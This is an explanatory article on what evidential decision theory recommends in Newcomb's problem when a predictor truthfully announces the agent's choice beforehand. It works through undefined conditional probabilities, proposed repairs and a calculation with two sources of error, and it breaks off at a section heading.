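# Evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem when the agent is told its choice in advance

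## Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory and the announced prediction

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. An agent must take either one box or two. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put a large sum in one of the boxes only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. EDT recommends taking one box, because learning that one has done so is a strong sign that the money is there. In a less familiar variant, the predictor truthfully tells the agent what it will choose before it chooses. The agent then already has the news that its choice would have given it, so it is much less obvious what EDT recommends.

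William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the original puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published an article on it in 1969, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles are dominance and the maximization of expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the puzzle as a case in which they conflict.

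### The boxes and the payoffs

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-box) or take both (two-box). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this. The prediction and the box's contents are settled before the agent chooses, so its choice can't change them.

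| | Prediction "one-box": opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Prediction "two-box": opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, includes a restatement of the problem by Nozick. It adds a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose by a random event, such as a coin toss.

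The prediction error rate e is the agent's probability that the prediction does not match the act, so a lower e means more trust in the predictor. The calculations below assume that e is the same whichever act the agent performs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor that has been right 99% of the time, so e is 0.01. With a perfect predictor, e is zero, and the agent is certain that prediction and act match. In Nozick's restatement, the predictor is "almost certainly" right, so e is slightly above zero.

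### Why evidential decision theory takes one box

EDT assigns each act a value, V(act), which is the expected value of the outcome conditional on the act and on everything the agent already knows:

V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × (value of the outcome of that act in that state)

The sum runs over the possible states, here "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". P(state | act) is the probability the agent gives to a state on the supposition that it performs the act. The formula yields a number only if the agent gives the act itself some probability above zero, which is easy to grant in the ordinary problem. If value simply tracks dollars, the 99% predictor gives:

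V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For a perfect predictor the probabilities become 1 and 0, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) sets out the resulting sums:

V(one-box) = 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000

V(two-box) = 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

One-boxing leads by $999,000 − $2,000,000e, so EDT one-boxes whenever e is below 0.4995. The predictor therefore only has to be slightly better than chance, with an accuracy above 0.5005. Many of the *Scientific American* readers who favoured one box did the same calculation and got the same cutoff. (The cutoff would be different for someone who values the last dollar of a million less than the first.) Whether the predictor is perfect thus makes no difference to EDT's verdict in the ordinary problem, but it starts to matter when the prediction is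 announced to the agent.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of whatever the act does not cause. The choice does not cause the contents of the opaque box, so CDT uses the same probability p that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the value of p. The dominance argument reaches the same conclusion without probabilities, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes, so the agent may as well do so without waiting for her advice. People who reason this way expect to leave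 with only $1,000, but reply that the million was never available to them. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, also defend two-boxing, but they reject the causal dominance principle as false and argue on other grounds.

Evidentialists answer that dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts. A student might reason that she will have more fun if she doesn't study, whether she passes the exam or fails it, and conclude that she shouldn't study. Her reasoning is plainly bad, though her decision table has the same structure as Newcomb's. EDT requires probabilistic independence, while CDT requires causal independence. The student's case meets neither condition, because studying affects passing. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about what is in the box but doesn't affect it, so only CDT's condition is met. Nozick considered the probabilistic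 restriction in his original essay but rejected it because of cases like the following. A man doesn't know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its bearers to scholarship; the other did not. The son would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player whether or not he has the gene, but choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has it. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason. However, of the first 148 letters from readers of the column, 89 favoured taking one box, as EDT recommends, and 37 favoured taking both. Philosophers still disagree after more than fifty years of argument. The announced version doesn't settle this disagreement, but it raises a different problem for EDT.

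### The announced version

In the announced version, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, as before. Then, before acting, the agent hears either "you will one-box" or "you will two-box". The statement is true, and the agent is certain of it. The agent acts while the opaque box is still shut, and the payoffs are those in the table.

The agent chooses only once, after hearing the announcement, so this is the choice the predictor has to predict. It must therefore predict how the agent will respond to the announcement, as well as what the agent would have done without it. An agent that would one-box if told nothing might two-box on hearing that it will one-box, and a predictor that ignored this could easily be wrong.

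The announcement matters for EDT in particular because of how EDT evaluates acts. As the article *Newcomb's Problem* describes it, the agent imagines hearing that it has made each of its possible choices, works out what it would then believe about the world, and makes the choice that would be the best news. In the ordinary problem, both pieces of news are hypothetical and either might still turn out true, but in the announced version the agent has already heard one of them. The rule for computing V is the same, but the probabilities used in it are different. If the agent hears "you will one-box" and has no doubt about it, its act credence for one-boxing (the probability it gives to performing that act) is 1, and its act credence for two-boxing is 0. EDT still needs a value for two-boxing to compare with, and that value is conditional on an event to which the agent now gives probability 0.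 *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that such conditional probabilities are undefined.

CDT still recommends two-boxing after the announcement. It does so because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, and this remains true even if the agent is certain which column it is in. One can still ask whether a causal decision theorist could hear a true announcement that it will one-box, but it would evaluate the two acts the same way before and after the announcement.

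### Prediction, act and contents

In Newcomb's problem, it is easy to confuse learning the prediction, learning the act and seeing the money. The prediction is a past event, the act is in the future, and the contents of the box are a present fact. The payoff table shows how they differ, with columns for predictions and rows for acts.

When the predictor is fallible, telling the agent the prediction leaves it uncertain about something different than telling it its choice does, although the two reports sound almost the same. If the agent learns that the prediction was "one-box", it knows what is in the box but not what it will choose, so it will get either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 (the left-hand column). If it instead learns that it will one-box, it is still uncertain about the contents of the box and will get either $1,000,000 or $0 (the top row).

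Learning the choice and learning the prediction can also lead to different probabilities. With e at 1%, an agent that learns it will one-box should be 99% confident that the box is full. If it instead learns that the prediction was "one-box", its confidence that it will one-box depends on its credence in one-boxing beforehand. If that credence was 50%, the answer is again 99%. If it was 10%, the chance of one-boxing with a matching prediction was 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and the chance of two-boxing with a mistaken prediction was 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the agent's confidence that it will one-box should be 0.099 / 0.108, or about 92%.

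If the predictor is perfect, learning the prediction is equivalent to learning the act. The agent can rule out the two cells in which prediction and act differ, the $0 and the $1,001,000, which leaves the left-hand column and the top row with the same single possible cell. "I predicted that you will one-box" therefore gives the agent the same information as "you will one-box". With any error rate above zero, however small, the mismatched cells remain possible and the equivalence fails.

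When a fallible predictor tells the agent "you will one-box", it can guarantee only that it has forecast one-boxing, because it has no other information about the act. To learn the act itself, the agent would need a better-informed source, such as a time traveller who has seen the choice. The predictor's report of its forecast can make the agent certain of its own choice only if the predictor is perfect.

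Seeing the money is closer to learning the prediction, since the predictor fills the box by a known rule and a full box means that it forecast one-boxing. The link is a little looser for an empty box, which under Nozick's extra rule could also mean that the predictor expected the agent to toss a coin. Seeing the money also doesn't depend on anybody's word, while an agent that hears a prediction has to trust the speaker. Much of the literature on informed agents in Newcomb's problem concerns the contents of the box. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) includes a "Newcomb with Looking", in which the agent first decides whether to look into the box. In the "Optional Newcomb" of Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), experimenters offer to keep the contents hidden for a dollar. These cases are related to the announced version,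 but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. Schwarz notes that an agent following EDT should two-box when the money is in plain view. In the announced version, the agent learns a fact about itself without seeing the money.

If the predictor is perfect, the agent can infer what the opaque box contains from the announcement. An agent that hears "you will one-box" knows that the box holds $1,000,000, and one that hears "you will two-box" knows that it is empty. Each then seems to be in the position of someone who has looked inside and can get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, except that each is also certain of what it is about to do. What does EDT recommend to an agent that has just heard which act it will perform? Can an agent that has heard "you will one-box" still take both boxes? Would an agent that follows EDT want to hear the announcement?

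## What happens when the other choice has probability zero

### Where the calculation breaks down

If the predictor is perfect and the agent is told "you will one-box", the agent becomes certain that it will one-box and that the opaque box is full.

EDT still has to compare the two acts. The usual definition of a conditional probability is a ratio, and for one-boxing it works as normal:

P(full | one-box) = P(full and one-box) / P(one-box) = 1 / 1 = 1

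V(one-box) is therefore $1,000,000. For two-boxing, the same definition gives:

P(full | two-box) = P(full and two-box) / P(two-box) = 0 / 0

This has no value. It is tempting to treat it as zero, because a perfect predictor would have left the box empty for a two-boxer, or as one, because the agent knows that the box is full. The definition supports neither answer. If x is the missing probability, all the definition requires is that x × 0 = 0, which is true whatever x is. In terms of x:

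V(two-box) = x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = $1,000 + $1,000,000x

If the agent hears "you will one-box", V(two-box) could be anything from $1,000 to $1,001,000. V(one-box) lies within that range, so the agent can't tell which act is better. If it hears "you will two-box" instead, V(two-box) is $1,000 and one-boxing has no defined value. V(one-box) would be $1,000,000y, where y is the missing probability that the box is full given one-boxing, so it could be anything from $0 to $1,000,000.

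The agent can't solve this problem by using the probabilities it had before the announcement. P(full | two-box) was well defined then, with a value of 0, but EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, which now includes what it was told. The agent therefore needs the probability that the box is full given both two-boxing and the announcement "you will one-box". With a perfect predictor and a truthful announcement, the combination of two-boxing and that announcement had probability zero even before the announcement was made.

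Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, states the ratio formula for conditional probability with its standard proviso that the condition must have a probability above zero. After the announcement, EDT's formula therefore doesn't apply to the other act, which now has probability zero. CDT avoids this problem because it doesn't condition on the act.

The problem can also arise without an announcement. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that has a sufficiently accurate description of its deterministic environment. The description implies what the agent will do, so every other act has probability zero and EDT can't evaluate it. A perfect predictor's announcement gives the agent the same knowledge of what it will do.

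### Leaving out the act without a value

The simplest repair is to compare only the acts whose values are defined. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their definition of EDT, which stipulates that an act with probability 0 "is not considered". On this definition, an EDT agent makes whichever choice it is told it will make. If it hears "you will one-box", one-boxing is the only act left to consider, so it one-boxes. If it hears "you will two-box", it two-boxes for the same reason and gets $1,000.

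Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same behaviour in an agent whose certainty comes from its prior beliefs. Their example is Eve, an EDT agent facing the ordinary Newcomb problem. If she is certain that she is disposed to one-box, she can't condition on two-boxing, so she one-boxes. She likewise two-boxes if she is certain that she is disposed to two-box. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that extreme enough credences about its own acts can make such an agent do anything, whatever else it knows. The effect doesn't depend on a predictor. If Eve is offered a choice between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1, she takes it, because she can't evaluate the alternative.

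In the $1 case, Eve takes $1 rather than $100 only because leaving the other act out gives her nothing to compare it with. The amounts play no part in her choice. The announced version has the same problem, since an agent that heard "you will one-box" would leave the transparent box behind even if it held ten million dollars. It would be strange to call this a recommendation when the agent would perform the same act whatever the payoffs were.

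According to Yudkowsky and Soares, two well-known amendments to EDT, Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure and Ellery Eells's version of the "tickle defence", can be seen as ways of pushing the act credence for one-boxing down to zero, after which Eve two-boxes. Both amendments use what an agent knows about its own deliberation. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite James Joyce's objection that EDT can hardly claim to be the correct theory of rational choice if EDT agents do well only when somebody else identifies the best act and gets them to believe that they will perform it. The announcement puts the agent in a similar position, except that the speaker isn't trying to help.

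In the announced version, the do-as-told agent has excellent evidence for its belief about what it will do, whereas Eve has no particular basis for her certainty about the $1. One could defend the agent on the grounds that its belief is true, but even a reasonable belief that one will do something is not a reason to do it. Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), holds that it is always a mistake to conclude that one should do something because one is likely to do it. The do-as-told agent doesn't strictly commit this fallacy, because it draws no conclusion about what it should do, but it acts exactly as an agent that committed it would.

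### Keeping every act possible

A second approach is to stop the zero from arising. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter do this in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Their agent acts repeatedly in an environment that contains it. It has a model μ of this environment, which includes probabilities for its own future actions, and there is a hidden state s that it can't directly observe. They require the model to be "action-positive":

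if μ(history | s) > 0, then μ(action | s, history) > 0

Every action must have nonzero probability, whatever the hidden state is and whatever has happened so far. The stated reason is that the agent could not deliberate about an action it could not condition on.

In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is what the opaque box contains, so the requirement means that two-boxing must have nonzero probability even if the box is full. This is impossible if the predictor is perfect, so the agent has to give up its certainty that prediction and act match. Suppose it still trusts the announcement as a report of the prediction. After "you will one-box", the box must be full, and if two-boxing has a tiny probability ε, then P(full | two-box) = ε / ε = 1. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. After "you will two-box", the box must be empty, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 and one-boxing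 nothing. EDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, as CDT does.

Requiring each act to have positive probability overall, but not in each hidden state, guarantees that every act has a value but doesn't determine that value. The value depends on whether the agent's small doubt concerns the prediction or the report of it. Suppose the predictor is perfect but the announcement might misreport the prediction. An agent that two-boxed after hearing "you will one-box" would then have to conclude that the announcement was false and the box was empty. Two-boxing would be worth only $1,000, so EDT would recommend one-boxing.

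The repair also makes the agent's model less accurate. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* acknowledges that the model will differ from reality, because the agent follows a deterministic policy but its model treats its actions as uncertain. The paper is concerned with planning, and for that purpose it assumes that the model is faithful in the ways that matter to the agent. This seems reasonable in general, but it is awkward in the announced version, where the agent has been told truthfully what it will choose and the repair prevents it from being certain of that.

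Some philosophers would say that the agent should never have been certain of its choice, because anything possible should have a positive probability, a principle known as regularity. Two-boxing is possible in the sense that nothing prevents the agent from reaching for both boxes, but it is incompatible with the agent's knowledge that the announcement is true. Hájek, who rejects regularity, notes that different senses of "possible" yield different versions of the principle. Only a version based on physical ability would rule out the agent's certainty, and it would also forbid people to be certain of many ordinary things about their own future conduct.

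Even where uncertainty is realistic, it may not help. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the reply that Eve should never be quite sure of taking the $1, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain at the wrong moment and cause her to take the $100. They answer with what they call the Cosmic Ray Problem. The choice is again between $1 and $100, and a cosmic ray will, with a vanishingly small probability, make the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. An agent that learns that this has happened must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray must be responsible, so:

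V(take $100) = $100 − $1,000 = −$900

V(take $1) = $1

Eve takes the $1, which confirms what she believed about herself. Both acts have positive probabilities and values, but she does no better than when she was certain.

Soares and Fallenstein use a similar example to argue that introducing uncertainty is only a partial and unsatisfactory remedy. They think conditioning creates a deeper problem. When EDT conditions on an act the agent almost never performs, the most probable explanation is usually a malfunction, so EDT counts the consequences of the malfunction for or against the act. They think this correlation between the act and a malfunction has no bearing on what would happen if the agent simply chose the act.

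The same difficulty affects an agent that is almost sure of an announcement. Suppose it has heard "you will one-box" and can imagine itself taking both boxes only because of a stray cosmic ray that the predictor failed to foresee. The opaque box would then be full, so V(two-box) is $1,001,000 and EDT recommends two-boxing. But an agent that follows this recommendation takes both boxes because of its calculation, not because of a cosmic ray. Its assumption about why it would two-box was therefore false, whereas Eve's belief about herself came true when she acted on it.

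### Taking conditional probability as basic

Hájek thinks the ratio is the wrong way to understand conditional probability. One of his reasons is that an agent might have no probability at all for some proposition G. The ratio is then undefined, even though the probability of G given G should still be 1. He would prefer EDT to use primitive conditional probabilities, which the agent does not calculate from unconditional ones. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each worked out axioms for such probabilities in the 1950s.

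With primitive conditional probabilities, the agent may have a perfectly definite probability that the box is full given two-boxing, even though two-boxing itself has probability zero. What the axioms don't do is determine the number. They replace the ratio with a multiplication rule:

P(full and two-box) = P(full | two-box) × P(two-box)

Once the agent is told "you will one-box", two-boxing has probability zero. The equation P(full and two-box) = x × P(two-box), where x is the probability that the opaque box is full given two-boxing, then becomes 0 = x × 0. Any value of x satisfies this, so the agent has to settle x by a further judgment about what the box would hold if the agent two-boxed.

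The judgment is hard because the agent can't suppose that it takes both boxes and keep all of its beliefs. It believes that the announcement was "you will one-box", that the announcement matched the prediction, and that the prediction matches its act. If it concludes that the predictor made a mistake, then the prediction was "one-box" and the box is full, so x is 1. If it concludes instead that the announcement was false or that it misheard, then the prediction was "two-box" and the box is empty, so x is 0. After "you will two-box", if the agent supposes that it one-boxes, y is 0 if the predictor made a mistake, because the box is empty, and 1 if the announcement was false or misheard, because the box is full.

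After "you will one-box", two-boxing is better only if $1,000 + $1,000,000x is more than $1,000,000, which requires x to be above 0.999. After "you will two-box", it is better only if y is below 0.001. In both cases, two-boxing is better only if the agent is more than 99.9% confident that the error would be the predictor's if it acted against the announcement. If x and y are both 0.5, the agent should one-box after either announcement. Two-boxing is then worth $501,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000 after the first announcement, and $1,000 and $500,000 after the second.

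| What the agent does about the missing value | After "you will one-box" | After "you will two-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the act with probability zero | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Gives each act some probability whatever the box holds, and trusts the report of the prediction | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Uses primitive conditional probabilities and would blame the predictor | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
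| Uses primitive conditional probabilities and would blame the announcement | One-boxes | One-boxes |

One argument for setting x to 1 is that the agent knows the million is in the box, and taking the other box as well can't make it vanish. This argument relies on subjunctive supposition, whereas EDT uses indicative supposition. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains the difference with the example of Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons. If the attempts had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapons. This is a subjunctive supposition. If one instead supposes, indicatively, that Germany did have the weapons in 1944, one keeps the knowledge that Hitler never used them and infers that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage.

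CDT uses a subjunctive supposition, in which the agent holds the contents of the box fixed and considers what it would get if it took both boxes. EDT uses an indicative one, in which the agent adds "I take both boxes" to its beliefs and makes the smallest changes that restore consistency. In the announced version, at least two small changes would do this, and they lead to opposite verdicts. An evidentialist who sets x to 1 because the money is already there has accepted the causal theorist's reason for two-boxing. This would be a significant concession, because the same chapter lists EDT's independence from causal notions among its advantages. She could still arrive at x = 1 on evidential grounds, for instance if she is more confident that she heard a short sentence correctly than that any predictor is infallible. But then her verdict depends on how firmly she holds each belief, and another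 evidentialist with the same evidence about the boxes could reasonably disagree.

The announced version is easier than versions in which the agent can deduce its own choice by logic or mathematics. In those versions, the agent must suppose a contradiction to evaluate the alternative, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that no formal definition of conditional probability yet works for false logical sentences. Two-boxing after being told "you will one-box" goes against what the agent believes, but it isn't a contradiction, so primitive conditional probabilities can handle it once the agent has made its judgment.

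### Whether an agent that is choosing can have act credences

All of these repairs assume that the agent has credences about its own acts while it deliberates. Several philosophers deny that an agent can, or should, have such credences. Their slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent can't sensibly treat its choice as open and also assign it a probability. If so, the deliberating agent has no credence in two-boxing, so the announcement doesn't set P(two-box) to zero.

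Giving up act credences would not by itself rescue EDT. As Hájek points out, Jeffrey's version of the theory, taken at face value, requires probabilities for acts because it divides by them. Without them, the ratio is undefined for both one-boxing and two-boxing, even in the ordinary problem. An evidentialist who gives up act credences therefore has to use primitive conditional probabilities in every decision.

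Spohn argues, in a passage Hájek quotes at length, that act credences (how probable an agent considers its own acts) play no role in its choice. An agent chooses the act it likes best, which depends on what it thinks would result from each act and how much it would like those results. Spohn adds an argument from betting. Suppose somebody offers an agent a bet that costs $90 and pays $100 if the agent one-boxes. For an ordinary bet, the agent would compare the odds with its credence. Here it only needs to ask whether a net gain of $10 makes one-boxing attractive enough, since it can decide for itself whether to win.

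Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, develops the betting argument further. Suppose an agent prefers act a to act b and is offered a bet that pays S if it does a. It has four options, since it can combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet. At any price below S, it does best to accept the bet and do a. Its fair betting rate on a is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, it must be certain that it will do a. Levi holds that an act is not an available option if the agent is certain it won't perform it, so a is the only option and there is nothing for a theory of choice to rule out. He concludes that a deliberating agent should have no credences about its own acts if those credences are to be used in the normal way to calculate expected value. He allows that it could have act credences that aren't used this way, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon".

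Wlodek Rabinowicz had objected that an agent might doubt whether it would go through with option a after accepting the bet, and so might reasonably refuse the bet. Levi replies that such an agent doesn't fully control its act, and that his argument concerns agents that do. This reply has some force, but it narrows the argument. Hájek objects instead to equating credences with betting rates. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because the bet would keep him awake. Bets on one's own choices likewise affect those choices, so they are a poor measure of what one believed beforehand.

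Hájek also doubts that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally, and he adds that it could be certain of this and still need time to work out which choice is the rational one. In the meantime it would be uncertain, and probabilities are the standard way to represent uncertainty. His most relevant argument here is about experts. If an agent treats some source Q as an expert on X, its credences should satisfy:

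P(X | Q(X) = p) = p

An agent that learns that an expert gives X a probability of p should give X the same probability. People treat weather forecasters roughly this way. A perfect predictor is an expert on the agent's own choice, and it gives one of the acts a probability of 1. If the agent can't assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating, it can't defer to the predictor as it would to a forecaster.

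However, part of Hájek's case doesn't apply to an agent that has heard the announcement. His first argument is that deliberating agents are uncertain what they will do, but this agent is certain. He also cites Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent repeatedly raises its credence in whichever acts look better than its current mixture of inclinations, until one act has a probability of nearly 1. An agent that believes "you will one-box" starts where this process normally ends. If it uses EDT with ratios, it can't move away from one-boxing, because the value of two-boxing is undefined.

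### What an agent that believes the announcement can still decide

If Levi is right, the agent has stopped deliberating. It fully believes that it will one-box, so two-boxing is no longer what he calls a serious possibility, and only one option remains. He doesn't regard this as incoherent; it is what people ordinarily call having no choice. This makes the do-as-told reading of EDT easier to defend. The agent one-boxes without any recommendation from EDT because it has no decision for EDT to guide. EDT's failure to assign a value to two-boxing is then not a defect in the theory.

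Levi distinguishes full belief from merely assigning probability 1. If somebody tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but a sequence in which it doesn't is still seriously possible. An agent might likewise assign probability 1 to an announcement without fully believing it. By Levi's standard, the agent would then still have a choice between the two acts, but the ratio would still be undefined because the other act has probability zero. Levi's account therefore removes the problem only for an agent with full belief.

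Against this, Hájek argues that being certain of what one will do doesn't take away any of one's abilities. Someone who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white. In the announced version, the transparent box is within reach and nobody is stopping the agent from taking it. Hájek also thinks that a person who has made up her mind can keep deliberating to check that she is doing the right thing. An agent that has heard "you will one-box" can still ask whether one-boxing is the better act, and the question seems fair. To answer it, an EDT agent would need the primitive conditional probability that the ratio couldn't supply, and its answer would depend on whom it would blame if the announcement turned out to be wrong.

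Liu and Price propose a way for the agent to believe the announcement and still choose. They compare deliberation to an airport arrivals board, which has no current information while its flaps are turning, although the previous display may be on record somewhere. Similarly, an agent that is deciding what to do is updating its view of what it will do, and its earlier credence is suspended until it finishes. They don't think this is only a matter of limited attention. They argue that, from the agent's own point of view, "What am I going to do?" becomes the question of what to do, which the agent answers by considering the merits of the acts, not evidence about its own behaviour. A digital assistant in the agent's pocket could keep making predictions throughout, but it bears no responsibility for the choice and so isn't part of the agent that chooses.

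Liu and Price think much of the disagreement is about words. Joyce treats an agent's partly formed intentions as beliefs about what it will do, which sounds like a rejection of Levi's thesis, but he agrees with Levi that these beliefs should not influence the choice. In a companion paper on Frank Ramsey and Joyce, Liu and Price list Joyce with Rabinowicz and the philosopher Arif Ahmed among those who think the case for the thesis is weak or the thesis is plainly false. Price has also suggested, in a talk that Hájek reports, that an agent may keep credences about its acts while it deliberates if they are "muted" and don't guide its decision. Hájek wonders what a credence would be if it didn't do what credences normally do.

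The comparison with the arrivals board is weaker for a perfect predictor's announcement. A traveller stops relying on the old display because the new one may be different, and a person who suspends an ordinary credence about her own choice knows that she may surprise herself. The agent in the announced version, however, knows that its decision will match the announcement. It can disregard the announcement when choosing, but it can't regard the question as open in the way a traveller regards the arrival time as open.

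Suppose the agent disregards the announcement anyway. Hájek objects that credence gaps spread. If his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a credence that she will be worried without having the same credence that he will go. Liu and Price accept that gaps spread and see nothing wrong with it. With a perfect predictor, the opaque box is full if and only if the agent one-boxes, so an agent that suspends its belief that it will one-box must also suspend its belief that the box is full. It is then in the same position as an agent that has heard nothing, with P(full | one-box) = 1 and P(full | two-box) = 0 as primitive conditional probabilities. EDT recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing. The agent would reason the same way after hearing "you will two-box" and would take one box, so a perfect predictor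 could never truthfully tell it that it will take two.

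## Whether the agent two-boxes when the announcement is almost certain

A real agent would not be completely certain of either the predictor or the announcement. The predictor might have made its first mistake, or the speaker might have lied or read out the wrong card. If the agent gives each kind of error some probability, however small, the conditional probability that was undefined has a value again, and EDT recommends a choice that depends on how the two error probabilities compare.

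### Two sources of error

The calculation below uses the prediction error rate e and a misreport rate d, which is the agent's probability that the announcement doesn't match the prediction. It assumes that e is the same for both acts, that d is the same for both predictions, and that a misreport is equally likely whether or not the prediction is correct. It applies Bayes' rule to these assumptions and does not come from a published paper.

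Suppose the agent hears "you will one-box" and considers taking both boxes. The act would then disagree with the announcement, which can happen in only two ways. The predictor may have wrongly forecast one-boxing and the messenger reported this correctly, in which case the box is full. Or the predictor may have rightly forecast two-boxing and the messenger got it wrong, in which case the box is empty. If a is the agent's act credence for two-boxing before the announcement, these combinations have the following probabilities:

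P(two-box, full, "you will one-box") = a × e × (1 − d)

P(two-box, empty, "you will one-box") = a × (1 − e) × d

To get the probability that the box is full, given two-boxing and the announcement, divide the first by the sum of both:

P(full | two-box, "you will one-box") = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d]

The credence a cancels, so it makes no difference how likely the agent thought it was to two-box, as long as it gave two-boxing a probability above zero.

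If the agent one-boxes as announced, either nothing has gone wrong or both the predictor and the messenger have:

P(full | one-box, "you will one-box") = (1 − e)(1 − d) / [(1 − e)(1 − d) + ed]

This is very close to 1 when e and d are small. The same reasoning gives the probabilities after the other announcement:

P(full | one-box, "you will two-box") = (1 − e)d / [(1 − e)d + e(1 − d)]

P(full | two-box, "you will two-box") = ed / [ed + (1 − e)(1 − d)]

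### When EDT takes both boxes

Two-boxing adds a sure $1,000, but it may also lower the probability that the box is full. Each drop of 0.001 in that probability costs $1,000 in expected value, so EDT two-boxes only if the drop is smaller than 0.001. After "you will one-box", the drop is:

(1 − e)(1 − d) / [(1 − e)(1 − d) + ed] − e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d]

The drop after "you will two-box" is exactly the same, because each probability there is one minus a probability in this expression. EDT therefore gives the same verdict whichever announcement the agent hears. When e and d are both small, the drop is approximately d / (e + d), which is below 0.001 when d is less than e / 999. So EDT two-boxes after either announcement if misreports are less than about a thousandth as likely as prediction errors. If they are more likely than that, it one-boxes after either. (At d = 50% the announcement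 is pure noise, and the formulas give the ordinary Newcomb problem, with its cutoff at e = 0.4995.)

Take a predictor that errs 1% of the time and a messenger that errs 0.1% of the time. Out of a million agents who two-box, the predictor wrongly forecasts one-boxing for 10,000, and the messenger correctly tells 9,990 of them "you will one-box". The predictor is right about the other 990,000, but the messenger misinforms 990 of them. Altogether, 10,980 two-boxers hear "you will one-box", and 9,990 of them, or about 91%, have a full box. Two-boxing is therefore worth:

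V(two-box) = $1,000 + 0.9098 × $1,000,000 ≈ $911,000

One-boxing is worth about $999,990, so EDT one-boxes.

If the messenger instead errs only once in a million reports, almost exactly 10,000 of the million two-boxers hear "you will one-box" because the predictor was wrong, and on average only about one hears it because the messenger was wrong. The probability of a full box given two-boxing is then about 99.99%, which makes two-boxing worth about $1,000,900. One-boxing is worth within a few cents of $1,000,000, so EDT two-boxes.

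The table gives the values for a predictor that errs 1% of the time, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Misreport rate d | "You will one-box": V(one-box) | "You will one-box": V(two-box) | "You will two-box": V(one-box) | "You will two-box": V(two-box) | EDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $999,898 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $1,102 | One-box |
| 0.1% | $999,990 | $910,836 | $90,164 | $1,010 | One-box |
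| 0.001% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,011 | $989 | $1,000 | Two-box |
| 0.0001% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,901 | $99 | $1,000 | Two-box |

At d = 0.001%, the expected payoff of two-boxing is only $11 higher, so the cutoff is close, at about one misreport in 99,000 for this predictor. A CDT agent two-boxes in every row because it assigns the same probability to a full box whichever act it chooses.

The independence assumption can fail. If an agent always did as it was told, every misreport would cause a prediction error, because the agent would perform the act that the predictor had not forecast. The two kinds of error would then be perfectly correlated. An agent that follows EDT's verdict here performs the same act whatever it hears, so the assumption is at least consistent with its behaviour. If the errors are correlated for some other reason, such as a messenger who lies mainly when the predictor has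 erred, the agent has to compare the probability that only the predictor erred with the probability that only the messenger did.

### Whether to blame the predictor or the messenger

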